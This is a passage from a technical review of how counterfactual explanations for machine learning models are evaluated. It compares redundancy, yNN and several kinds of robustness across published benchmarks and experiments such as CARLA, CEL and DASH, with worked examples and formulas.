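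The paper itself assigns its metrics to five properties: sparsity, similarity, actionability, plausibility and validity. Taking one metric for each (L0, L1, fixed features, yNN and success) gives every property the same weight:

| Method | Published mean of eight metrics | Mean of one metric per property |
|---|---|---|
| ONB-MACF | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| NICE | 0.808 | 0.788 |
| DiCE | 0.752 | 0.806 |
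| Growing Spheres | 0.654 | 0.688 |
| CEM | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| FACE-KNN | 0.501 | 0.551 |
| Wachter | 0.448 | 0.458 |
| CRUDS | 0.353 | 0.439 |
| CLUE | 0.293 | 0.377 |

ONB-MACF stays first, but DiCE overtakes NICE. The order of DiCE and NICE depends on which of the similar metrics are used. If redundancy replaces L0, DiCE stays ahead by 0.839 to 0.830, but if L∞ replaces L1, NICE leads again by 0.746 to 0.737. NICE's clear second place in the published ranking thus depends on counting similar metrics several times. CRUDS remains near the bottom in either version because it also fails often and changes fixed features.

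The rescaling can also let one very bad method make all the others look equally good. On Saheart, Wachter's method had an average squared distance of 158.312, compared with 0.652 for NICE and 1.099 for FACE-EPS. After rescaling, NICE gets 0.996 and FACE-EPS gets 0.993. Without Wachter's method in the comparison, they would get 0.41 and 0.

Failures also affect the metrics unequally. CRUDS found no counterfactuals on Saheart or the Titanic data. Its success rate counts those two datasets as zero, but its yNN of 0.886 is an average over the other six. Counting the two as zero would lower its yNN to 0.664.

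ONB-MACF's strong yNN comes partly from its design. The method covers the data with balls, each centred on a data point and extending to the nearest point with a different prediction. To explain a decision, it moves from the factual towards the centre of a nearby ball of the other class until the prediction changes. If the ball has radius $R$ and the counterfactual lies a distance $s < R$ from its centre, every data point of the original class is at least $R - s$ from the counterfactual. When at least five points of the new class are closer than that, yNN is 1.

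The method scored 1 on five of the eight datasets but only 0.201 on COMPAS, where CEM scored 0.984. The paper attributes the method's difficulties there to the dataset's many fixed and categorical features, which leave few suitable places to move to.

Equal weighting also ignores differences in what readers need. On the Titanic data, where the model predicts who survived, NICE had a redundancy of only 0.16 and a respectable yNN of 0.775. But it changed the passenger's gender in 135 of 200 cases and age in 82. These changes are useless as recourse but valuable to an auditor, and the paper uses them as evidence that the model relies on features it should not use.

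### Benchmarks in 2026

Furman and colleagues' main comparison in *CEL* (July 2026) measures success, distance, the share of features changed and plausibility, but not redundancy or yNN. The share of features changed is no substitute for redundancy.

For plausibility, they use the log-likelihood

$$\log q_1(x'),$$

where $q_1$ is the density of people with the desired prediction. They estimate it with a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns a probability distribution, because earlier research had found this type of estimator superior. In the terms used above, the density is roughly $Q_1$ divided by the volume of the ball. A counterfactual with savings of 500,000 dollars would score badly because nobody is nearby, and one surrounded by rejected applicants would score badly because few accepted people are. This measure therefore fits the idea of data support better than yNN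 does.

The log-likelihood depends on how well the flow has learned the data, and it has no fixed scale, whereas yNN ranges from 0 to 1. It may also favour methods that search for high density, such as PPCEF, which uses a flow to generate its counterfactuals and which two of CEL's researchers helped to develop. PPCEF and C-CHVAE had high log-likelihoods in the comparison. C-CHVAE's yNN was very low on Adult, but Redelmeier and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for it on Give Me Some Credit, so its standing evidently depends on the dataset as well as the measure.

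CEL's protocol fixes the data splits, preprocessing, models, feature constraints and metric definitions. Every method explains the same logistic regressions and neural networks, and five-fold cross-validation repeats the experiment on five different splits of each dataset. This makes differences between methods less likely to come from the set-up. A fixed protocol does not determine which properties matter, and Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every property.

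Some researchers doubt that plausibility deserves so much weight. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, warns that focusing narrowly on it can lead people to trust untrustworthy models. If a model accepts absurd applications, a method that returns only realistic counterfactuals will hide the fault. Altmeyer proposes that explanations should first be faithful to the model's behaviour.

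*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed et al., June 2026) keeps the name yNN but changes the formula. Its yNN is the average distance from a counterfactual to its nearest training points, so lower is better, and it does not use the model's predictions. The values are therefore not comparable with CARLA's. On Adult with a linear model, they range from 0.136 for CFRL to 3.400 for Growing Spheres. The benchmark does not include redundancy among its metrics.

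They report that changing few features often makes counterfactuals less plausible, or less stable when the data shift. Their COMPAS results with a linear model suggest the opposite for plausibility. The twelve methods that changed exactly one feature had an average yNN of 0.05, while the four that changed all seven averaged 0.26, which is worse.

Ahmed and colleagues also checked their versions of 27 methods against the original publications. All 32 figures they compared for CFVAE came within 15 per cent of the published ones. Only one of four did for Growing Spheres, and the mismatches included the number of features changed. For Wachter's method, FACE, REVISE and CRUDS, they had neither the original code nor the original data, so they tested only the basic idea on small artificial problems.

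Both CARLA scores survive in CHARM Lab's library, which still computes yNN in its original form. The lab's GitHub account, charmlab, lists it as "recourse_benchmarks". The library gives each method a reproducibility level:

| Level | Requirement | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An implementation without a reproduction script | 14 |
| 1 | One published result reproduced, such as one dataset with one model | 7 |
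| 2 | Several results reproduced | 3 |
| 3 | All of the original paper's results reproduced | 0 |

A new method must reach level 1 to enter the library's overall benchmark. The levels apply to the methods, not the scores, so even a level 3 method could have a misleading redundancy or yNN score.

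## Whether a high yNN score means a counterfactual is robust

A counterfactual can be robust to some kinds of change and not to others. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, distinguish four kinds of robustness. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns £50,000 and tells her that £55,000 would be enough:

| Robustness to | What changes | What should stay the same |
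|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The lender retrains its model on newer data | £55,000 is still enough |
| Model multiplicity | The lender chooses another model that is about equally accurate | £55,000 is still enough |
| Noisy execution | The applicant ends up earning £54,900 or £55,100 | The lender still accepts her |
| Input changes | A second applicant differs slightly from the first | The second applicant gets similar advice |

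Retraining usually keeps the model's structure and changes its parameters, whereas under model multiplicity the alternative can be a different type of model trained on the same data. Jiang and colleagues also report that robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are independent in general, even for linear models, so a counterfactual that has one may not have the other.

None of these changes enters the yNN formula, which counts existing data points under one fixed model. Two almost identical applicants could receive opposite advice, one to earn more and the other to borrow less, and both counterfactuals could score 1. Noisy execution comes closest to what yNN checks, because every neighbour is the counterfactual plus some displacement. But those displacements depend on which other people are in the data. If the nearest person earns £4,000 more and has two fewer children,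 the lender's approval of that person is weak evidence that £54,900 would be enough.

### Two counterfactuals on a line

For example, a model might have one feature and accept every value above 0.50. In the first dataset, five people with favourable predictions have values of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, and everyone with an unfavourable prediction is at 0.20 or below. A counterfactual at 0.501 has those five people as its nearest neighbours, so its yNN is 1. If the boundary moves to 0.51, the model rejects the counterfactual.

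In the second dataset, five people with unfavourable predictions have values from 0.45 to 0.49. One person with a favourable prediction is at 0.95, and the others with favourable predictions are above 1.20. The five nearest neighbours of a counterfactual at 0.80 are the person at 0.95 and four of the people with unfavourable predictions, so its yNN is 0.2. The counterfactual keeps its favourable prediction even if the boundary moves to 0.79.

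The ranking is the same under noisy execution. If people miss their target by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error equally likely, the first counterfactual fails 49 per cent of the time and the second never fails.

Model multiplicity can reverse the ranking of the two counterfactuals by robustness. Nobody in the first dataset has a value between 0.20 and 0.60, so a model's boundary could lie anywhere in that gap without changing anyone's classification. The corresponding gap in the second dataset runs from 0.49 to 0.95. If every position in each gap were equally likely, the first counterfactual would remain valid 75 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent. Which counterfactual is more robust therefore depends on the kind of change one expects.

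When the boundary moves within a gap that contains no data points, the neighbours' predictions stay the same, and so does yNN. The first counterfactual has five favourable neighbours whether the boundary is at 0.21 or 0.59. A model's boundary can move in these gaps because the data do not determine its position there.

### The argument from equally good models

These examples show that a high yNN score doesn't guarantee robustness, but yNN could still be a useful proxy if counterfactuals with data support usually stay valid longer. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) give the best-known argument for this in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. The closest counterfactual lies just past the first model's boundary, where a second model may classify it differently. Models are more likely to agree about a counterfactual that lies among people they classify correctly.

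The paper compares two kinds of counterfactual. A sparse one is the closest point with a favourable prediction. A data-support one is the closest such point that could also occur in the real population. If $\rho$ is the density of that population, their costs are

$$c_S = \min_{f(x') > \theta} \|x' - x\|, \qquad c_D = \min_{f(x') > \theta,\; \rho(x') > 0} \|x' - x\|.$$

The extra condition can only remove candidates, so $c_D$ is never below $c_S$. The paper also argues that $c_D$ is at most twice $c_S$. Let $x_S$ be the sparse counterfactual, and suppose that some realistic, favourable point $v$ lies at least as close to $x_S$ as the factual does. Then

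$$\|x - v\| \le \|x - x_S\| + \|x_S - v\| \le 2\|x - x_S\|.$$

The proof assumes that such a point exists. If realistic people with favourable predictions are all far away, a counterfactual with data support can require a change much more than twice as large.

A further result bounds how much a person must change to satisfy two models at once. The bound grows with the difference between the models' scores for people whom at least one of them rejects. Two models with similar overall accuracy can therefore still lead to advice that requires large changes if they disagree about rejected applicants.

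The evidence that counterfactuals with data support are more likely to survive comes mainly from the paper's experiments. The survey credits the paper with theoretical results showing this, but the propositions are about cost, and the one that compares the two kinds of counterfactual under a new model uses upper bounds on the costs instead of the costs themselves.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci used the Give Me Some Credit dataset and 8,291 home-equity applications from HELOC. They chose Growing Spheres and AR as the sparse methods and their own autoencoder method, C-CHVAE, as the data-support method. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others whose error rates were within 0.05 of the first model's. Some of these other models were the same type as the first, while others replaced a linear model with a random forest or the reverse.

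C-CHVAE's counterfactuals survived more often in every task and with almost every model. The exception was on HELOC, when the researchers moved from a random forest to linear models. They plot the survival rates but don't give the numbers. According to the survey, C-CHVAE's rates were much lower than 100 per cent.

One rejected borrower shows where the advantage may come from. The borrower had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. AR's counterfactual had one fewer payment that was 30 to 59 days late, but added two that were 60 to 89 days late. C-CHVAE's counterfactual had no late payments, like most correctly approved borrowers. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also required larger changes on both datasets.

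Those larger changes make the result hard to interpret. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals may have survived because they were among real borrowers, because they were further past the boundary, or both. Separating the explanations would require comparing counterfactuals that are equally far past the boundary but differ in how many real borrowers are near them.

The experiment also tested a method without calculating yNN. A method designed for data support can still have a low yNN score, as C-CHVAE did in Redelmeier and colleagues' later comparison, where its score on Adult was close to zero. Evidence about one measure of realism also may not carry over to another. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues found in *Does Target Class Matter?* that plausibility measures for image classifiers frequently disagree.

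### Near the data and near the boundary

Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) put data support to a harder test in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*. They worked with XGBoost, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. In one experiment they removed a single customer from the German credit data and retrained the model. In another they trained a model on half of the HELOC training data and its replacements on the other half. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed favourable, with the average outlier score on HELOC, where +1 means that every counterfactual looks like ordinary data and −1 that none does:

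| Method | German credit, one customer removed | HELOC, other half of the data | Outlier score, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking (seeks the closest counterfactual) | 72.9% | 18.7% | 0.40 |
| FOCUS (seeks the closest counterfactual) | 72.8% | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| FACE | 84.4% | 89.4% | 0.68 |
| Nearest favourable data point | 92.5% | 35.1% | 0.81 |

The two methods that return real data points did better in both experiments, as expected from the 2020 argument. But on HELOC, almost two thirds of the nearest favourable data points failed, even though they looked the most realistic of all. The nearest accepted person tends to be someone the model only just accepts. FACE's counterfactuals were about three times as far from the factuals, and most survived.

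Dutta and colleagues therefore measure the model's behaviour around a counterfactual directly. They draw $K$ random points $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from a normal distribution centred on it, and define its stability as the average score at those points minus their standard deviation:

$$R(x') = \bar{f} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(f(z_i) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}, \qquad \bar{f} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(z_i).$$

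They used 1,000 points and a spread of 0.1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores around two counterfactuals both average 0.70. If every sampled point around the first scores 0.70, its stability is 0.70. If half the points around the second score 0.95 and half score 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.25 and its stability is 0.45. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises regions where the model's output changes abruptly, which is common with decision trees.

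The sampled points surround the counterfactual closely even where data are scarce, whereas yNN uses whichever people are nearest. Stability also uses the scores themselves, so a neighbour at 0.51 counts for much less than one at 0.95, while yNN counts both equally as favourable.

The paper gives a guarantee for real data points whose stability is at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is above 0.5. If retraining changes the score of such a point with a standard deviation of at most $V$, and the expected new score is higher than the stability, then

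$$P\bigl(f_{\text{new}}(x') < 0.5\bigr) \le \frac{V^2}{V^2 + (\tau - 0.5)^2}.$$

With $V = 0.1$, the probability of failure is at most 50 per cent for $\tau = 0.6$ and at most 10 per cent for $\tau = 0.8$. Data support affects this bound through $V$, because the researchers assume that retrained models vary less where there are data. A small $V$ helps little when $\tau$ is barely above 0.5. The bound also depends on the researchers' unproven assumption about the expected new score.

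The RobX algorithm takes a counterfactual from any method and moves it towards stable data points until it passes the test. On HELOC, this raised the survival rate of the nearest favourable data points from 35.1 to 100 per cent, but also raised the average L1 distance from 0.96 to 1.61.

Robustness can also increase while realism falls. When the researchers raised the target score for FOCUS from 0.5 to 0.8 on HELOC, its survival rate rose from 29.5 to 100 per cent, but its outlier score fell from 0.36 to −0.70. Most models would accept an applicant who is exceptional in every respect, even though she may resemble nobody in the data.

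Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, found the same pattern with neural networks. They checked each counterfactual on 15 retrained models. These are the average survival rates for four of the methods, with the local outlier factor on HELOC in its original form, where values near 1 are normal:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC | Outlier factor, HELOC |
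|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE (closest counterfactual) | 48.5% | 25.6% | 63.3% | 22.0% | 1.40 |
| NNCE (nearest favourable data point) | 76.1% | 43.3% | 88.9% | 35.9% | 1.05 |
| ST-CE (data point that passes a stability test) | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 1.04 |
| ROAR (optimised for robustness) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 6.94 |

Real data points survived more often than the closest counterfactuals on all four datasets, though by only 14 percentage points on HELOC. NNCE and ST-CE both return real data points and look equally realistic on HELOC, so the stability test must account for most of the difference between their survival rates of 35.9 and 100 per cent. ROAR was just as robust, even though its counterfactuals were far from the data.

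### Testing robustness directly

The figures above are examples of validity after retraining, the most common direct test. A researcher generates counterfactuals for the current model, trains $T$ replacements $f_1, \dots, f_T$, and counts how often the favourable prediction survives:

$$\text{validity after retraining} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_t(x'_i) > \theta\bigr].$$

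The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same calculation tests model multiplicity if the replacements are other accurate models. The calculation requires access to the training data, and the result covers only the replacements the researcher tried. Removing one customer is a much milder test than switching to the other half of the data.

For noisy execution, the survey describes the invalidation rate. Like Kinjo's robustness score, it involves a random error $\delta$, but it is the probability of losing the favourable prediction:

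$$\mathrm{IR}(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[f_b(x') - f_b(x' + \delta)\bigr].$$

One can estimate the invalidation rate by adding many random errors to a counterfactual and running the model on each result, without retraining. In the example on a line, the invalidation rates were 0.49 and 0. The estimate depends on the size of the errors, which should reflect how precisely people can follow the advice. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, build this kind of robustness into the search for counterfactuals. Their method guarantees a minimum level of robustness, and they stress that more robustness usually means moving further from the factual.

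Sampling can miss failures, but the interval method of Jiang and colleagues can rule them out for a limited set of model changes. It replaces each model parameter with a range and finds the lowest score that any combination of values within those ranges could give. If that score is still favourable, no change within the ranges can invalidate the counterfactual.

Their simplest example is a logistic regression that accepts a person when $-x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0. The factual is (0.7, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.7, 0.7), which lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose retraining can change each weight by up to 0.1. The worst case for the counterfactual is

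$$-1.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = -0.14,$$

so the guarantee fails. Raising the second feature to 0.86 gives a worst case of −0.77 + 0.774 = 0.004, which is just enough. The required change has grown from 0.20 to 0.36. With a neural network, finding the worst case takes an exact optimisation program, because the ranges pass through several layers.

A counterfactual can fail the interval test and still survive retraining. On Give Me Some Credit, the counterfactuals from a method called RBR survived all the retraining, but none passed the interval test for the larger of the two ranges. Passing the test guarantees robustness only if the model's parameters stay within the ranges, and retraining from scratch can change them by much more.

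Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025), in *RobustX*, collect such tests in a Python library. It has five robustness measures:

- validity after retraining
- the interval test
- a faster, probabilistic version of the interval test
- validity across several equally good models
- the stability of the explanations when the input changes slightly

yNN is not one of them. In the library's worked example, a small neural network classifies a dataset named ionosphere, and 102 cases need a counterfactual. The nearest favourable data points all change the prediction, but only 51.6 per cent pass the interval test. None of the closest counterfactuals pass. RNCE, which searches for the nearest data point that also passes the test, reaches 100 per cent, and its average distance is 6.03 compared with 5.76 for the plain nearest data points. In this example, full robustness to small model changes cost about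 5 per cent more distance once the search tested for it.

### Sparse advice when circumstances change

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, study what happens when adverse events interfere with following a counterfactual's advice. They separate the features a person has to change from those that should stay the same.

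A setback to a changed feature pushes the person back towards where she started. For example, someone who has to save 1,000 dollars might manage only 900. If the counterfactual is the closest one possible, any such setback loses her the favourable prediction, because otherwise the point she reached would be a closer counterfactual. She can always recover by continuing in the same direction, and the extra change needed equals the size of the setback.

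A disturbance to a feature that should have stayed the same can do permanent damage. A borrower cannot reverse a rise in inflation, and a defendant cannot undo two years of ageing during court delays. Sparse advice changes fewer features, so more of them are exposed to this risk.

This gives redundant changes a use that the redundancy score does not measure. In the earlier loan example, where the threshold is 1.5, the smaller loan alone adds 2 points and is enough for approval, but dropping the shorter term and the larger savings reduces the margin from 2.5 to 0.5. If the applicant then achieves only 70 per cent of the loan reduction, her score is 1.4 and the lender refuses her. With all three changes, the same shortfall would leave her at 3.4. The additional changes may still not be worthwhile, since she has to make them whether or not anything goes wrong.

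Virgolin and Fracaros tested random forests and neural networks on five datasets about credit, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. They first checked whether an ordinary search finds robust counterfactuals by accident. With random forests, its counterfactual was roughly the same as the one found by a search for both kinds of robustness in 54 per cent of cases on house prices, 27 per cent on credit, 6 per cent on reoffending and none on income. This is an indirect test, because a different counterfactual could still be fairly robust.

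They then applied 100 random disturbances to each counterfactual. When counterfactuals were chosen without considering robustness, reaching the goal often took five to ten times the planned effort, and on the income data it could take more than 100 times. Robust counterfactuals took one to seven times as much effort as ordinary ones before any disturbance, but usually needed far less additional effort afterwards.

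For the features that should stay the same, the researchers use a score that closely resembles yNN. They generate $m$ disturbed versions of the counterfactual, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and calculate the share that keep its prediction:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_b(z_i) = f_b(x')\bigr].$$

The points in this score represent things that could plausibly happen to the person, but the score cannot guarantee robustness. The researchers point out that, for an arbitrary model, one neighbour's prediction cannot be inferred from another's, because the model's favourable region could be full of holes. Real models are usually smoother, and searching for a high score often made the counterfactuals more robust. But even with 64 sampled points per counterfactual, this search still didn't protect them enough on the credit and income data, and yNN uses only five points.

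## The 2026 DASH experiment, in which the two scores disagree

The closest counterfactual to a person lies right at the decision boundary, where counterfactuals tend to score well on redundancy and poorly on yNN. The experiment Pal and colleagues published in October 2026 shows this clearly, because their method, DASH, finds changes that are nearly the shortest possible, and they report both scores.

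DASH explains neural networks that behave like a linear model within each of many small regions of the data. It first tries changing one feature at a time. At the most promising points, it uses the network's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary and tries steps of several lengths towards it. After at most ten rounds, it moves the best counterfactual back towards the factual as long as the prediction stays favourable. The result only has to clear the threshold by 0.0001.

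Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine earlier methods on Adult, COMPAS, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. For each dataset they trained three networks at each of five depths, from 2 to 32 layers, and searched for counterfactuals for 50 people per network. Each search minimised one of three distances: L1, L2 (Euclidean distance) or L∞ (the largest change to any one feature). In 94.6 per cent of the 9,000 searches, DASH returned a valid counterfactual within 5 per cent of the shortest distance that any of the ten methods found.

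### The scores at a depth of eight layers

In the appendix, Pal and colleagues report CARLA's scores for every method. They define redundancy and yNN as CARLA does, and take yNN's five neighbours from the training data. "Valid" is stricter than CARLA's success rate, because a valid counterfactual must also obey the rules about which features may change and in which direction.

The figures other than success and validity are medians over each method's valid counterfactuals, whereas CARLA reports averages. A median yNN of 0.000 means that more than half of the counterfactuals have no favourable neighbour, but the average could be well above zero. If 80 of 150 counterfactuals scored 0 and the other 70 scored 0.4, the median would be 0 and the average 0.19.

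These are the results for three of the methods when they minimised L2:

| Dataset | Method | Valid | L2 distance | Features changed | Redundancy | yNN | yNN-dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | DASH | 100% | 0.526 | 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.904 |
| Adult | Wachter | 77% | 1.428 | 5 | 3 | 0.000 | 1.430 |
| Adult | NICE | 100% | 1.491 | 3 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.897 |
| COMPAS | DASH | 98% | 0.138 | 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
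| COMPAS | Wachter | 88% | 1.417 | 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.117 |
| COMPAS | NICE | 98% | 0.144 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.026 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DASH | 99% | 0.036 | 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.048 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Wachter | 97% | 0.035 | 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.047 |
| Give Me Some Credit | NICE | 98% | 0.039 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.046 |
| HELOC | DASH | 100% | 0.180 | 21 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.302 |
| HELOC | Wachter | 100% | 0.178 | 22 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.303 |
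| HELOC | NICE | 100% | 0.314 | 6 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.294 |

On Adult, DASH has the best possible redundancy and the worst possible yNN. Even its yNN of 0.600 on Give Me Some Credit is low, given that about 93 per cent of the borrowers in that dataset have the favourable outcome. The network's depth makes little difference. On Adult, the median redundancy and median yNN are both 0 at all five depths. On HELOC, DASH always changes 20 or 21 of the 23 features, with a redundancy of 1 and a yNN of 0.

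NICE has the same redundancy as DASH on every dataset and a higher yNN. It copies values from a real person with the favourable prediction, so its counterfactuals move towards people with that prediction instead of taking the shortest path to the decision boundary. This adds less than 10 per cent to the distance on COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, but about 75 per cent on HELOC.

The last column, yNN-dist, is the average distance from the counterfactual to the same five neighbours. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses the same kind of measure, called "closeness". yNN-dist partly makes up for the fact that yNN doesn't measure distance. On COMPAS, Wachter's method has twice DASH's yNN, but its counterfactuals are nearly five times as far from their neighbours. These counterfactuals are about 1.42 from the factuals, which suggests that they usually switch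 a category, because a switch between two one-hot columns alone gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

On HELOC, DASH and NICE place their counterfactuals about equally close to real borrowers, at distances of 0.302 and 0.294, so the difference in yNN comes from how the model classifies those borrowers. Distances are harder to compare between datasets. Adult has 108 columns after one-hot encoding, and one mismatched category there adds more distance than DASH's average on Give Me Some Credit.

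### Why 21 changes can have a redundancy of 1

A linear model explains the HELOC result. Suppose the factual's score is $\Delta$ below the threshold and the counterfactual has to clear the threshold by $\mu$. The changes must then add $\Delta + \mu$ to the score. A change of a given Euclidean length raises the score most when it is proportional to the weights, so the closest counterfactual has

$$x'_j - x_j = (\Delta + \mu)\,\frac{w_j}{\|w\|_2^2}, \qquad a_j = w_j(x'_j - x_j) = (\Delta + \mu)\,q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{w_j^2}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

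Every feature with a nonzero weight changes. Every contribution $a_j$ is positive because the weight appears squared, and the shares $q_j$ add up to 1. A change counts as redundant only if its contribution is smaller than the margin, which here is just $\mu$. The condition is therefore

$$q_j < \frac{\mu}{\Delta + \mu}.$$

With DASH's margin of 0.0001 and a factual 1 point below the threshold, a change is redundant only if it contributes less than 0.01 per cent of the total. If 21 features have equal weights, each contributes about 4.8 per cent, so redundancy is 0.

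Other distances lead to different counterfactuals. Suppose a model has two features with weights 3 and 4, and the factual is 1 point short. Ignoring the tiny margin, the closest counterfactuals are:

- Under L2, the features change by 0.12 and 0.16, which contribute 0.36 and 0.64 points.
- Under L1, only the second feature changes, by 0.25, and contributes the whole point.
- Under L∞, both features change by about 0.143, which contributes 0.43 and 0.57 points.

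Redundancy is 0 in all three cases because undoing any change leaves the score too low. The three cases have 2, 1 and 2 changed features, respectively.

DASH's results for the same 150 HELOC borrowers follow this pattern:

| Distance minimised | Features changed | Redundancy | yNN | yNN-dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.416 |
| L2 | 21 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.302 |
| L∞ | 21 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.324 |

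A counterfactual with low redundancy is therefore not necessarily sparse. In a linear model, a counterfactual that changes 21 features with zero redundancy is irreducible, but changing only two features by larger amounts might also be enough to change the prediction.

The derivation is only approximate for these networks because they are not linear overall. Pal and colleagues prove that their boundary estimate is exact if the whole step stays within one of the network's linear regions. Limits on the features also matter, since a feature cannot change if the helpful direction is forbidden. On Adult, the rules leave four numerical features free to change, and DASH's median number of changes is also four. The table gives separate medians, so the HELOC counterfactuals with 21 changes may not be the ones with low redundancy. But PGD-bisect and FAB, two other methods that look for the nearest boundary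 point, also have medians of 21 changes, with a redundancy of 0. The pattern evidently comes from minimising L2 rather than from something peculiar to DASH.

The redundancy count does detect the small, useless changes that a gradient search can leave behind, as the HELOC results for Wachter's method show. The method changes about as many features under L1 as under L2 (20 and 22), but its redundancy is 9.5 under L1 and 1 under L2. The best L1 counterfactual usually changes few features, but a gradient search can come close to its distance while leaving many of these useless changes. On HELOC, the L1 distance for Wachter's method was only 11 per cent greater than DASH's. Under L2, small changes to many features are part of the best solution.

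With enough features, some contributions become small enough to count as redundant even in a nearly optimal counterfactual. In another test, Pal and colleagues turned images of a handwritten 3 into ones the network classifies as an 8. DASH changed 473 of the 784 pixels under L2, with a redundancy of 71.5, and 11 pixels under L1, with a redundancy of 0. The yNN was 0.000 in both cases.

Advice that requires all twenty-one changes is also fragile. In the linear example with equal weights, falling 1 per cent short on a single change lowers the score by about 0.0005 points, nearly five times the margin.

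### What happens further past the boundary

An obvious way to raise yNN is to keep going in the same direction, away from the unfavourable people near the boundary. Suppose the counterfactual goes $c$ times as far as the boundary, with $c$ slightly above 1. Each contribution grows to $c\Delta q_j$ and the margin to $(c-1)\Delta$, so a change is redundant when

$$q_j < 1 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

The right-hand side starts at 0 and rises with $c$, so redundancy can only stay the same or increase. With 21 equal weights, redundancy jumps from 0 to 21 once the counterfactual goes just over 5 per cent further than necessary.

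yNN rises more gradually. Let $t$ be the distance past a flat boundary and $r$ the radius of the ball that holds the neighbours. If the data were evenly spread across HELOC's 23 features, the expected score close to the boundary would be about $\tfrac{1}{2} + 1.93\,t/r$. Take a factual 0.18 from the boundary and a radius of 0.30, which are similar to the distances on HELOC. Going 5 per cent further makes $t$ equal to 0.009 and raises the expected yNN from 0.50 to 0.56. To reach 0.60, the counterfactual would have to go about 9 per cent further than necessary. By then, every change that supplies less than about 8 per cent of the total would be redundant.

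Real data are unevenly spread, and the HELOC counterfactuals start from a median yNN of 0 rather than 0.5. If few people with the favourable outcome lie beyond the boundary, moving a counterfactual further past it may not raise yNN.

The scores need not conflict when a counterfactual changes only one feature, because its redundancy is 0 however far it goes past the boundary. Greedy, another method in the comparison, changes features in steps of 0.1, so it often overshoots the boundary. On COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, it typically changed one feature and had a yNN of 1.000 with no redundancy, but on Adult its yNN was still 0.000. Its counterfactuals were also farther from the original inputs, at a distance of 0.100 on Give Me Some Credit compared with 0.036 for DASH. Greedy also produced fewer valid counterfactuals, 85 per cent on COMPAS and 91 per cent on Give Me Some Credit.

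Realism and sparsity can also conflict for a reason unrelated to the margin. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares a method with and without a term that rewards plausibility. The term raised plausibility by about 20 per cent but made the counterfactuals less sparse and less varied. The paper attributes this to a graph of relationships between features, because changing one feature also changes those that depend on it. These additional changes would often count as redundant even if the counterfactual barely crossed the boundary.

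### Measuring boundary distance and data support separately

A low yNN can mean that a counterfactual is too close to the boundary, or that few favourable people are in that part of the data. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues measured the two separately in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026). They used images (shapes, handwritten digits and chest X-rays), film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries. An encoder, a neural network trained beforehand, turned each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings.

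For an embedding $z$, they calculated

$$d_{\mathrm{bd}}(z) = \frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad r_k(z) = \text{distance from } z \text{ to its } k\text{-th nearest example of the target class}.$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes, the target class is the second most likely one, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first quantity estimates the distance to the boundary, and is almost exact for a linear classifier. The second measures local support, and smaller values mean stronger support. The researchers set $k$ to 20. They then moved each embedding towards the target class, within a fixed radius and for a fixed number of steps, and recorded whether the prediction changed.

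Almost equally accurate models differed greatly in how often this search succeeded. On the handwritten digits, two models whose accuracy differed by 1 percentage point had success rates 65 points apart. On the film reviews, the success rates were 19 points apart, though accuracy was practically the same.

Retraining only the linear classifier had a similar effect. With one encoder for the film reviews, classifiers that started from different random values had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their success rates varied by 33 points. For one chest X-ray encoder, the range was only 6 points. The embeddings stayed the same, so the differences came from the position of the boundary. When the researchers deliberately moved the boundary by changing a training penalty, success fell as the average distance to it grew.

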